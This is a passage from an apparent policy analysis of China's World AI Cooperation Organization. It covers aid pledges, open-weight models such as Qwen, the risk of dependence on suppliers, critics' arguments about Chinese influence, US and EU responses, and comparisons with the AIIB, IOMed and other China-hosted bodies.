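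Even so, the pledge would greatly expand what China's government has been doing. A thousand places a year would fill 26 workshops of 38 people, or one every two weeks. The October workshop covered AI governance, ethics and industrial uses, and included visits to companies. This is useful for an official who has to draft a law or decide whether to buy a system, but it does not produce engineers. Yao thinks cooperation should go beyond "equipment procurement, platform access, or short-term training", toward local computing, universities and institutions that last. Xi's most precise promise is for short-term training, which is in the least ambitious category by that standard.

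The weather system MAZU is the best example of help that already works outside China. It combines forecasts and data to warn of several kinds of hazard, and Pakistan and the Solomon Islands are among the countries that have it. Floods and storms kill the most people where warnings are poor, so the need is hard to dispute. Reports differ on what Xi pledged. Fortune (2026) reported access for 30 countries, while Caixin Global described a deployment in 30. If use through the cloud counts, China had passed 30 before Xi spoke. If he meant full installations, China had seven in April and has to add 23 more, or 30 if he promised new ones.

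The application centers are harder to assess, because Xi gave no locations, staff numbers or budgets. China would develop them with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the African Union, the Arab League, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia (ASEAN) and of Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC). Many countries in these groups have not signed the WAICO agreement. Most of the African Union's 55 members, for example, are not founding members of WAICO.

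A country does not seem to need WAICO membership to receive anything Xi promised. Supporters can count this in China's favor, because China is then not buying signatures with aid. It also weakens one practical argument for joining. For now, members get a future vote and a better chance to influence the organization's work, while the training, the weather system and the centers are also open to non-members.

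### Free models and who can use them

Chinese open-weight models are probably the largest contribution so far. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen series had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers had made more than 200,000 modified versions. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one developer or automated system may download the same model many times. The modified versions are better evidence because somebody had to work on each one.

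Yao gives several examples from outside China. A team in Uganda built Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages, on Qwen 3. Because the team did not have to pay for the initial training, by far the most expensive stage, it could spend its money on local text and testing. Singapore's national AI program built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. In the United Arab Emirates, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners used Qwen's architecture for a reasoning model called K2Think.

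Economists call a good "public" if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. A model's published weights come close to meeting this definition. The UAE can use Qwen even though it has signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, and has not joined WAICO. At WAIC, Guterres praised China's open-source models as valuable for the world, according to Caixin Global.

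It is hard to credit WAICO with any of this, because Alibaba was publishing Qwen before Li Qiang proposed the organization. Alibaba also had its own commercial reasons, which could change. WAICO could still be useful if it paid for tests in neglected languages or helped governments choose among thousands of models. Companies tend to skip such work when the customers are poor, and it doesn't require an advanced laboratory.

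Countries that download free model weights still have to pay for computers to run them. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to four bits, a common setting, so it can run on one expensive gaming graphics card. The largest open models are far bigger. A news headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. At the same compression, its weights alone need about 1.4 terabytes, nearly ninety times as much, which takes data-center equipment costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. A university in Maseru could run the smaller model in its own building, but would probably have to rent a server abroad for Kimi K3.

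### Computing power, laboratories and money

Xi did not offer chips, data centers or computing time in his speech, and he named no sum of money. Yao calls computing power the "material foundation" of cooperation between rich and poor countries, so its absence is the largest gap between what poor countries need and what Xi offered. Yao recommends that technologically advanced countries provide computing power as aid, and that China support data centers and supercomputers in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Xi did not adopt these proposals in July.

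The founding announcement also did not explain how WAICO would pay for its work, according to Entrepreneur's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape*. The one large sum to come out of WAIC, more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion), was for 32 AI projects that are all in Shanghai, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

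Outside WAICO, Chinese companies are building computing capacity abroad, mostly where they expect customers. Tencent plans to invest over $150 million in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba has opened a second data center in Dubai. These are ordinary investments in rich countries, and WAICO's poorest members have less to offer investors. The projects therefore do little to narrow the AI divide, although Yao lists them among China's contributions to that goal.

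Larger countries can arrange much of this help for themselves, as Brazil has done. Brazil and China signed a memorandum on AI that covers infrastructure and training when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited China in May 2025, according to Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025). Brazil's science ministry and Serpro, the state data-processing company, then made an agreement with the Chinese company iFlytek. According to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026), one aim of the agreement is to transfer knowledge to Brazil.

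In August 2026 Lula announced a partnership with Huawei and iFlytek to expand Brazil's supercomputing and develop Portuguese-language models, as described in Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). Brazil also has a national AI plan worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years, and it would have had both the plan and the partnership without signing the WAICO agreement.

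Joint laboratories follow the same bilateral pattern. Brazil's National Institute of the Semi-Arid Region and China Agricultural University have set one up to develop AI and machinery for family farms, which commercial suppliers often ignore. South Africa's discussions are at an earlier stage. According to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026), its science department signed a letter of intent with Huawei in 2025 on adapting communications technology for local use, but such letters commit neither side to much.

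Smaller countries have less bargaining power, and a joint organization could help most by increasing it. Twenty governments that want a model for reading chest X-rays could negotiate one price, share the cost of testing and insist on support in their own languages. WAICO's plan to match supply with demand could develop into this kind of joint purchasing, or it could equally become a trade fair where Chinese companies meet each country's ministers separately.

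The UN is another possible source of help for poorer countries. A UN-supported network for AI capacity-building started work in Geneva on 5 July 2026, eleven days before the WAICO signing, with a Kenyan university among its founding members, according to JKUAT (2026). Guterres said at WAIC that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined the network, and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. The lack of a fund is the most obvious gap in both the network and WAICO.

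### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Critics object that free models and training may make countries dependent on Chinese companies. An official who learned on Huawei's software is likely to buy it, and a ministry that has built its services around one supplier will find it expensive to switch. Critics also worry that Chinese technical standards will spread in the same way.

Yao explains well how a country becomes tied to one cloud supplier, though mostly with large Western companies in mind. The country adopts one company's cloud early because it has no alternative. Moving its data elsewhere later costs money, contracts may make this harder, and its staff know only one system. None of this depends on the supplier's nationality. In Cambodia, a company named ByteDC uses Huawei's software to run what Yao calls a "sovereign cloud" for ministries and banks. The data stay in the country, but a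 Cambodian bank that wanted to leave would face the same difficulties as one that had chosen an American supplier.

Supporters answer that open weights are different. A government that has downloaded Qwen can run it on its own machines, without an internet connection and without Alibaba's knowledge. Alibaba can't switch that copy off or raise its price. Local engineers can retrain it on their own texts and change how it responds. Singapore's program built earlier versions of its model on Llama, from the American company Meta, before moving to Qwen. It didn't need anyone's permission to switch, and it could leave Qwen in the same way.

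This reply is strong for models but weaker for everything around them. A downloaded copy keeps working but becomes outdated, and a country that wants a better model in two years depends on some company still releasing one for free. Publishing the weights also does not reveal how the developer trained the model. Yao cites Stanford's finding that companies kept the training code private for over nine in ten of their notable 2025 models. Local engineers can test and alter such a model, but they may not find every fault or bias it came with.

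The reply covers hardware least. Yao describes Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a complete sovereign AI system, and mentions a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese chips. Malaysia can decide where its data go and who uses the service, but like nearly every country, it will need a foreign supplier again when the chips wear out.

Countries can reduce the risk by buying from rival suppliers. During Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakhstan's AI ministry signed a strategic partnership with Huawei, one of more than 70 Chinese-Kazakh documents together worth over $15 billion on paper. The Times of Central Asia reports that a month earlier, Kazakhstan had announced $10 billion of AI agreements involving the American companies Firebird and NVIDIA. Kazakhstan can do this because it has the energy, minerals and money to attract both sides. Lesotho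 has much less to bargain with, so its independence will depend more on whether its trainees learn to run and modify any open model, or only to use the products of the company that taught them.

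## The case against it: a channel for Chinese influence

Anyone who imports technology can become dependent on a supplier. WAICO's critics also worry that the Chinese government will use this dependence, with WAICO's help, to spread its own way of governing AI. Most of those who have made this argument in detail work at research institutes and human rights groups. Governments outside the organization have said surprisingly little about it in public.

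### The argument, step by step

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. **China proposed the organization and hosts it.** Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, sees it as part of a Chinese strategy of setting up parallel institutions. He made the point in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Slovak institute for Asian studies.
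2. **Most members have little AI industry of their own.** SESEC raises this, and leaves open whether the members will end up with real pluralism or with Chinese-led standards.
3. **They will therefore take the technology on offer.** Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Huawei already holds critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several developing countries. In his view this gives Beijing leverage over the standards they use.
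4. **Chinese ideas about state control of information come with the technology.** Basu holds this too. Caster puts more weight on training courses and official networks, which he thinks slowly change what governments regard as good practice.
5. **Members then defend those ideas elsewhere.** Basu expects China to build a preliminary consensus inside WAICO and use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, likewise expects "a standing constituency for its UN positions".
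6. **"Respect for sovereignty" shields members from criticism.** Caster says that in practice the principle means deference to governments that censor and monitor their citizens.

Basu comes closest to making the full argument that the organization is a channel for Chinese influence, but he doubts that China will fully succeed. A decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet governance did not persuade developing countries to align with them, and he expects these countries to keep dealing with several powers at once. His statement in May 2026 that they had not backed the institutions China was proposing is now out of date, because 28 governments besides China signed the agreement two months later.

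Some of the evidence about motive comes from China. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng urges the country to use open-source technology and low prices to gain commercial and geopolitical influence in third countries. Di is an academic, so this is evidence of what Chinese strategists discuss rather than of government policy.

Wanting influence is not unusual, either. Basu himself compares China's aims to how the United States shaped the early internet's rules to suit its values and companies. The objection to WAICO therefore depends on what China would use its influence to promote. For example, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that Xi wants AI to remain under human control, which in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

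### Chinese models are spreading anyway

Chinese models have become popular without help from WAICO. Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Digital Watch's *China gains ground in global AI race* reports that the American companies Pinterest and Airbnb chose Chinese models for their price and flexibility. A ministry in Lesotho might choose them for the same reasons.

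Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor content on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever it is run. This is technically plausible. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers comply partly by training models to avoid certain subjects. That training changes the model's weights, so a copy on a server in Nairobi can avoid the same subjects as one in Beijing.

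Engineers can undo much of this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had avoided, such as those about Tiananmen Square, and published the result. The risk is greatest in the countries WAICO most wants to help, because their school systems may lack engineers who would notice the gaps, and a government that dislikes protests might welcome them.

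Chinese models may not stay open. According to Chatham House, Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that companies that give their models away struggle to make a profit and may lack the money to keep competing. If China closed its best models, it would have more control over foreign users but probably fewer of them.

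Kazakhstan is a useful test of whether a country without leading AI companies has to follow China. It developed its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, while its teachers use generative AI under licenses from OpenAI. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) argues that such a country can still choose, but only among options that others have defined.

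### How a technical standard spreads

WAICO's standards could matter even if they are voluntary. Suppose a capital city wants to buy 5,000 cameras with face recognition. The software turns each face into a string of numbers, called a template, and stores it in a particular format. The officials writing the tender have to specify a format, and they copy one from a standard they learned about on a training course. Every company that wants the contract then has to follow that standard, which the companies that helped write it already follow.

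A few years later the border police want cameras too. They need to search the city's records, so they buy equipment that reads the same format. A neighboring country does the same so that it can exchange lists of wanted people. No treaty required these purchases, but switching to another format would now mean replacing equipment in two countries.

A format can make some searches very easy for the police, though it doesn't determine whom they may search for. If the standard has a field for ethnicity, every system that follows it can sort people by ethnicity, and only a law or a conscientious official will prevent the police from doing so. A technical document can therefore have political effects that the buyers never discussed.

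Language models are a less worrying case so far. Alibaba and DeepSeek both let developers use their models through an interface that works like OpenAI's so that customers can easily switch to them, but this also makes it easy to switch away. The most common way of connecting software to a Chinese model is therefore an American design, which spread because developers already used it.

Blablová thinks norms and standards may spread as countries install Chinese infrastructure and build Chinese models into their systems. She doubts that formal documents will be China's main route to influence. If she is right, the contracts that companies sign at WAICO's meetings would deserve more attention than the Council's resolutions.

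### What happened in Zambia

Zambia, now a founding member of WAICO, has already had a dispute over Chinese technology and political surveillance. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Zambian officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran an opposition news site, and had helped locate the bloggers so that the police could arrest them. A spokesman for the ruling party told the newspaper that the telecommunications regulator worked with Huawei against what he called fake news. Huawei rejected the allegations.

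The reporters did not find that the Chinese government had ordered the spying or that Huawei's executives in China knew of it. They also did not find that anything special about Huawei's equipment made the spying possible. By their account, Zambian officials wanted to catch their critics, and the technicians on hand knew how to do it. President Edgar Lungu, whom the site had criticized, lost the next election despite the spying.

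The Zambian case supports the worry that a government that already wants to monitor its opponents can do it better with skilled foreign help. This is a narrower worry than the export of a political system. WAICO plans to supply skills, so much would depend on what its courses teach. Basu also mentions allegations that Chinese companies put backdoors (hidden access points) into equipment abroad so that China could spy. The Zambian case doesn't support those allegations, because the spying served the Zambian government.

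### Sovereignty as a shield

A week after the WAICO signing, in a paper for a UN meeting on digital security, China restated its position that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths of technological development. Caster objects that this treats state control of information as one legitimate choice among several, even though international human rights law limits that control.

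The principle could keep awkward subjects off WAICO's agenda, but it does not change a member's other obligations. For example, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds Zambia whatever the Council in Shanghai decides to discuss. Governments have also censored the internet without WAICO's help. Basu lists Iran, Russia, Indonesia and India, which has not joined WAICO, among the countries that shut down the internet, block content or use surveillance to control it, and he attributes the spread of such controls mainly to domestic politics.

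Caster's more serious claim is that membership makes these practices look normal. A minister criticized for a surveillance law could reply that it follows guidance from an organization of 38 states. Nobody can test this claim yet, because WAICO has issued no guidance. One sign that Caster is right would be wording from WAICO documents reappearing in members' laws or UN statements.

WAICO's 29 founding members and the nine states that joined within a month make up just under a fifth of the UN's 193 member states. They could not win a vote there alone, and China didn't need them for its 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. A reliable group of supporters would help China more on divisive subjects, such as whether companies, researchers and campaigners should have a role in governing AI alongside governments. Caster says China prefers forums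 where governments decide among themselves. WAICO fits that preference, since only states can be members.

### The comparison with the Belt and Road

Observers in both China and Europe have compared WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University argues in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* that ports, railways and telecommunications widened China's influence, and that its AI plans could do the same in the digital sphere. SESEC also sees a resemblance. Caixin Global reports that Tokayev himself proposed his "digital bridge" with China as a Belt and Road project.

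Through both the Belt and Road and WAICO, China appeals to shared development while seeking customers, and it announced broad aims for each before settling the details. Their legal forms are nearly opposite. The Belt and Road has no founding treaty and no council in which other countries could outvote China. It consists mostly of bilateral agreements with China, often with loans from Chinese state banks. WAICO has a treaty and a council but no announced funding.

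Critics often say the Belt and Road leaves poor countries in debt. Cooperation on open-source AI could do the same if countries borrow to build data centers, even though the models themselves are free. Hao expects China's influence to grow most if this cooperation requires new infrastructure across the Global South.

Countries have also left the Belt and Road without much difficulty. Italy joined in 2019 and withdrew in 2023, after its ministers complained that membership had done little for Italian exports. Panama announced its exit in February 2025, under American pressure. In June 2026 it joined the American-led Pax Silica, and the US government is planning a pilot project there to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for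 economic affairs, has said countries could together "basically block" the Belt and Road by denying China ports and transport routes.

### What the United States has said

The US government objects to Chinese influence in international bodies and also to most international rules for AI, so it would probably dislike WAICO even if another country hosted it. It made both objections in its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, days before Li Qiang proposed the organization. The government criticized international efforts that promote "burdensome regulations" (quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026) and complained that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

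Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has bluntly opposed global rules. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, he said the way forward lay in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. A Chinese diplomat could have used almost the same words, though Kratsios meant freedom from international regulators, while Caster's complaint is about freedom from human rights scrutiny. Kratsios went further in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

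American officials made a similar argument at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that they said heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. Helberg said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was discussing joint work on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes.

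The closest the United States has come to a statement about WAICO itself is a leaked draft letter, which Reuters reported on 14 August, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). The State Department drafted it for the 35 signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement, a symbolic declaration of shared aims from June. In it, the department warned that membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The draft does not name China or WAICO.

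In the Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post carried, an unnamed US official said more directly that China's initiative was designed "to advance a competing vision for AI" and doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in both camps. Kazakhstan, which appears to be the only country in both, had caused alarm in Washington. The department declined to comment on the leak and, according to Alekeyev, had still not sent the letter by 9 November.

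Forcing countries to choose could easily help WAICO, because Chinese officials can say that their organization lets members work with anyone. Qi and Yin (2026) emphasized this contrast in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, published in the state-run Global Times. Ian Bremmer, an American political analyst, considers Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but questions the demand for exclusive loyalty. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), he asks why governments should bet on Trump policies that may not last. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July reported that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models, because the US government had delayed the release of an Anthropic model.

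### Europe, India and Japan

The European Union has set out an alternative without criticizing WAICO by name. Its statement at the Geneva dialogue, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), based the EU's approach on international human rights law and called for companies, researchers and civil society to take part. The EU made the statement nine days before the signing in Shanghai. It has also joined Pax Silica, along with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, but it has not accepted American views on regulation. "Our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation," one EU representative said, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

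Caster wants Europe to take WAICO more seriously. He calls Serbia's decision to become a founding member a "wake-up call", because a European state has lent early legitimacy to an organization that he thinks exists to normalize China's approach. *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, describes the Shanghai meetings as an attempt to unite developing countries around the Chinese vision of AI governance. Ukraine is not a neutral observer, since it is at war with Russia, one of WAICO's first members.

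The Indian government does not appear to have commented publicly on WAICO, but the Indian business press has covered the influence argument. For example, Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* mentions critics' fears that China's model would increase state influence over technology. Japan's government does not appear to have taken a public position on WAICO, but it was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica in December 2025.

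### Whether outsiders should engage

A 2025 editorial in Nature argued that other countries should engage with China's efforts on AI governance. The timing supports this view because WAICO has not yet settled its rules of procedure or chosen its first projects, and outsiders will find both harder to change later. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement in any multilateral forum would improve its chances of progress. Several also feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would make AI governance look like a contest between two blocs.

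Critics answer that taking part benefits China even if the participants change nothing. Guterres attended only as a guest, yet Xinhua used his praise in its report on the founding. A democratic government's membership would be even more valuable, because China could cite it whenever somebody called the organization a Chinese project.

How much influence a newcomer could get in return depends on how many countries join with it. One or two European members would need the support of many others to block a decision. If all 27 EU states joined the present 38 members, they could together block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority, since 22 of the 65 votes would be enough. No such move is expected, and a single government that joined in the hope of reforming the organization would have little power to do so.

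Outsiders can also offer WAICO's members the training, computing power and local-language models they joined to get. This would give those countries an alternative to Chinese suppliers without requiring anyone to endorse an organization in Shanghai. The United States has been moving away from this kind of work. Basu notes that it has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build digital skills. Chinese officials have noticed. Semafor described a side meeting at a UN conference where they promoted open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere.

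Observer status would be a compromise, since an observer lends the organization less prestige than a member does. But the Council has to grant that status, so no outsider can become an observer until the Council starts work. The first members may adopt the rules of procedure before any observers are admitted.

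## The case that it will matter little, and what earlier China-hosted bodies became

Several analysts doubt that WAICO will have the real effects that its supporters and critics both expect. They point out that its purpose is very broad, that nobody has announced a budget, a staff or a work program, and that most of its members have little AI to share. Some expect it to serve mainly as a place where developing countries agree on a common position before wider talks. Other bodies that China founded or hosts offer some evidence on whether these analysts are right.

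### Why analysts doubt it

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, has doubts about WAICO because, she writes, China's earlier efforts to found technology governance organizations have not been particularly successful. Her comment, in a set of expert views published by DigiChina's *Forum* at Stanford University, doesn't name those organizations. One of them may be the World Internet Conference, a yearly meeting in Wuzhen that China turned into an international organization in 2022 and that is still known mostly for the meeting. Schaefer thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive than most, but she wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes it is gaining traction.

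Blablová, in the CEIAS collection, calls WAICO an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. This description has some merit. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand its network of AI cooperation centers, which predates the treaty. For example, China set up a center with BRICS in Shanghai in January 2025 and has another with Laos. If WAICO put its name on such centers, its first annual report could look impressive even if nothing had changed for Laos. A project that several members paid for or staffed would be better evidence that WAICO was adding to what China already does.

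Even Caster, who warns about the influence WAICO could gain, describes China's bid for leadership in AI governance as "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

There is reason to doubt that WAICO will have enough money. According to Magliveras, members will pay annual contributions on a scale derived from that of the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept donations, but no amounts are known. An estimate in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, puts the cost of political coordination by an international AI organization at roughly $50 million to $500 million. The same article argues that such a body would have to pay its experts, because the volunteer model of the UN's climate panel would work less well for AI. If 38 members split even $50 million equally, each would owe about $1.3 million, a lot for a government like Lesotho's, so either China would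 have to pay most of the cost or WAICO would have to do less.

Members could also pool what they already have. CERN, the European physics laboratory, works this way, but several of its members are rich, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays only about a fifth of the budget. Only one WAICO member, China, has a large AI industry. The others can offer useful material for building AI, such as text in their own languages, medical images and in some cases cheap electricity, but few have computing power or advanced models to share.

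Magliveras adds a legal reason for doubt. Under Article 15, the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so with China's ratification and Russia's acceptance, one more state could be enough. In a Council of three, two members make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. Magliveras says this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. If few other states then ratify, he expects the organization's future to be "in the balance" and some members to consider leaving, which they may do on a year's notice.

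### A caucus of developing countries

The most systematic attempt to predict what WAICO will be is *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It compares WAICO with fourteen other AI governance bodies and documents. The team finished its draft in June, before the signing, so it had to judge WAICO by its stated plans.

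They scored each of the fifteen 0, 0.5 or 1 on how strongly it emphasizes each of several principles. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2.0, the same as a BRICS statement on AI, and the African Union's AI strategy scored +1.5. The UN's two new AI bodies scored 0, the Global Partnership on AI −1.0 and the EU's AI Act −2.0.

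WAICO scores closest on this scale to other documents from China and the developing world. Guey and colleagues therefore think WAICO fits best as a place where developing countries build a common position and carry it into larger forums, which they call "a caucus with an address". They also considered whether it would compete with Western-led groups or complement the UN, and found both plausible. Inferring WAICO's role from these scores is rather loose, because a text's wording shows what its drafters care about, not what an organization will do. The team also had no independent check on its scoring.

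A second score measured each body's formal structure, with one point each for a published charter, voting rules, a budget, a secretariat and a clear definition of membership. WAICO got 1 out of 5, tied for last with China's 2023 initiative. The July agreement supplies a charter, voting rules and terms of membership, and it provides for a secretariat and a budget. WAICO would now score at least 3, which is what the UN's two bodies got. It has not yet announced any employees, so a body can clearly score well on this scale without doing anything.

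If WAICO worked as a caucus, its Secretariat might send members a draft paragraph before the UN General Assembly negotiated a resolution on access to computing power. The members would settle the wording in Shanghai, and their diplomats in New York would all propose the same text. Togo, whose mission has few people to follow AI, would get a position without writing one, and China would get 37 other governments behind wording it helped to draft. UN negotiators usually look for consensus on such resolutions, so it would be hard to delete a paragraph that 38 states defend.

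China can already do much of this without WAICO. Basu describes a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China co-chairs with Zambia and which includes eighty countries and UN entities, about twice as many participants as WAICO has. He credits the group with tabling China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building. If WAICO turns out to be only a caucus, its advantages over the group would be a permanent staff and a yearly session where members can vote.

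A caucus can still achieve a good deal. The Group of 77, the developing countries' main negotiating bloc at the UN, has a very small secretariat and no power over its members. But at the 2022 climate conference in Egypt it won agreement on a fund for countries damaged by climate change, after rich countries had resisted one for three decades. The bloc's members agreed on what they wanted, and the rich countries had money to give. WAICO's members would probably agree that they want cheaper computing power, but they would find it harder to agree on who should provide it, since China is both a member and one of the two main suppliers.

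The doubters differ on what would change their minds. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin suggested watching over 90 days for a first substantive work program and a request for observer status from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Neither seems to have appeared by the start of December, though an observer request was always unlikely before the Council's first meeting. Guey and colleagues predicted that most members would be developing countries and that the treaty would set no political test for joining. Both predictions have proved right so far, but they concern who joins and would hold even if WAICO never ran a project.

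### Four earlier bodies

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in Beijing lends money for infrastructure such as roads and power lines. The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong helps states and companies settle disputes by agreement through a neutral mediator. The International Mangrove Center in Shenzhen works to protect coastal forests. The World Data Organization in Beijing promotes the exchange of data across borders. Jennings's *From banking to AI, these are the key international economic bodies* describes a growing network of such bodies in China and links it to Chinese frustration with American unilateralism.

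| | AIIB | IOMed | Mangrove Center | World Data Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Bank set up by treaty | Treaty organization | Center with member states and an establishment agreement | Non-profit association registered in China |
| Signing to entry into force | 179 days | 91 days | Unclear | No treaty |
| First meeting of members | 22 days later, January 2016 | 52 days later, October 2025 | July 2026 | March 2026 |
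| Head | Zou Jiayi, from China | Teresa Cheng, from Hong Kong | Interim secretariat | Tan Tieniu (chairman) and Yang Jie (secretary-general), from China |
| Who pays | Members' capital, borrowing and income from loans | Hong Kong provided the building; contributions unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| China's share of votes | About 26 percent | 1 of 19, if votes are equal | Unclear | Members have equal votes; Chinese share unclear |
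| One result | Four loans worth $509 million in its first six months | A shipping dispute settled in a day | 13 observers admitted | An agreement with the DONA Foundation |

WAICO has a treaty, equal votes for its member states, and a seat in the country that proposed it. That separates it from the World Data Organization, which is often mentioned alongside it. SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* reports more than 200 members from over 40 countries, nearly 70 percent of them companies. That title's comparison with the World Trade Organization is misleading, because the data body is non-governmental and, as Cheng (2026) reported in *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing*, will not set binding rules.

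Even so, by November the data organization had five branches, covering health care, shipping, open-source data, energy and data cooperation with Southeast Asia, according to Gao (2026), in *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录*. It had also signed a memorandum with the DONA Foundation, a Swiss body that oversees the system behind the permanent identifiers on academic papers, and had hosted its first international forum with China's internet regulator and a state data company. A new organization can open branches, sign memorandums and hold forums quickly because none of these requires members to give anything up. If WAICO spends its first year doing the same things, we will learn little about whether it matters.

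The Mangrove Center shows how slowly even an uncontroversial body can develop. Xi proposed it in November 2022, but its Council did not meet until July 2026. The International Mangrove Center's *Welcome Observers* (2026), a paper for that meeting, records that an interim secretariat had invited 40 organizations to become observers since December 2025 and that 13 had accepted, including WWF International. The Center admitted them by "silent assent", meaning that no member state objected within a month. It also had the advantage of growing out of the Convention on Wetlands, a treaty with its own secretariat and well over a hundred member states, while WAICO has to build relations with other organizations from the beginning.

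### Why the bank is a poor guide

The AIIB is by far the most successful of the four. Its 57 founding members included Britain, Germany and France, which joined even though the United States had urged its allies not to. The bank succeeded for reasons that mostly do not apply to WAICO.

Members of a development bank get shares in it in return for their money. AIIB members pay a fifth of the share price and promise the rest in case the bank needs it to cover its debts. With some $100 billion of capital behind it, the bank can borrow cheaply from investors, lend at a slightly higher rate and pay its staff from the difference, so it does not have to ask governments for money every year. WAICO would spend its members' contributions and then need more. It may earn something from joint projects, according to Magliveras, but it has no capital to borrow against.

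The bank's votes mostly follow its shares. China put up almost $30 billion and has about 26 percent of the votes. The most important decisions need 75 percent, so China alone can block them. It therefore had little to fear from putting so much money into an institution it shared with others.

China has one of WAICO's 38 votes, or less than 3 percent. Equal votes reassure small countries, but they also give China less reason to pay for the organization. A government that can't control how a Council spends its money may prefer to fund its own projects, as China did with the training places and other help that Xi announced in July. That could leave WAICO's members with very little to vote on.

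The bank also needed more than three members to start. Its treaty required ratification by at least ten states that together held half of the capital, so it opened with a substantial group of governments that had money at stake.

### The closest match

Of the earlier bodies, IOMed most resembles WAICO. Both are treaty organizations that China proposed and hosts, and both appeal widely to developing countries but little to the West. IOMed's convention was to take effect thirty days after the third ratification, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Convention* from AALCO, a legal body of Asian and African states. IOMed's *Basic Documents* page lists 19 states that have completed the process of joining, and 12 of them have also signed the WAICO agreement, including Pakistan, Kenya, Serbia and Cuba.

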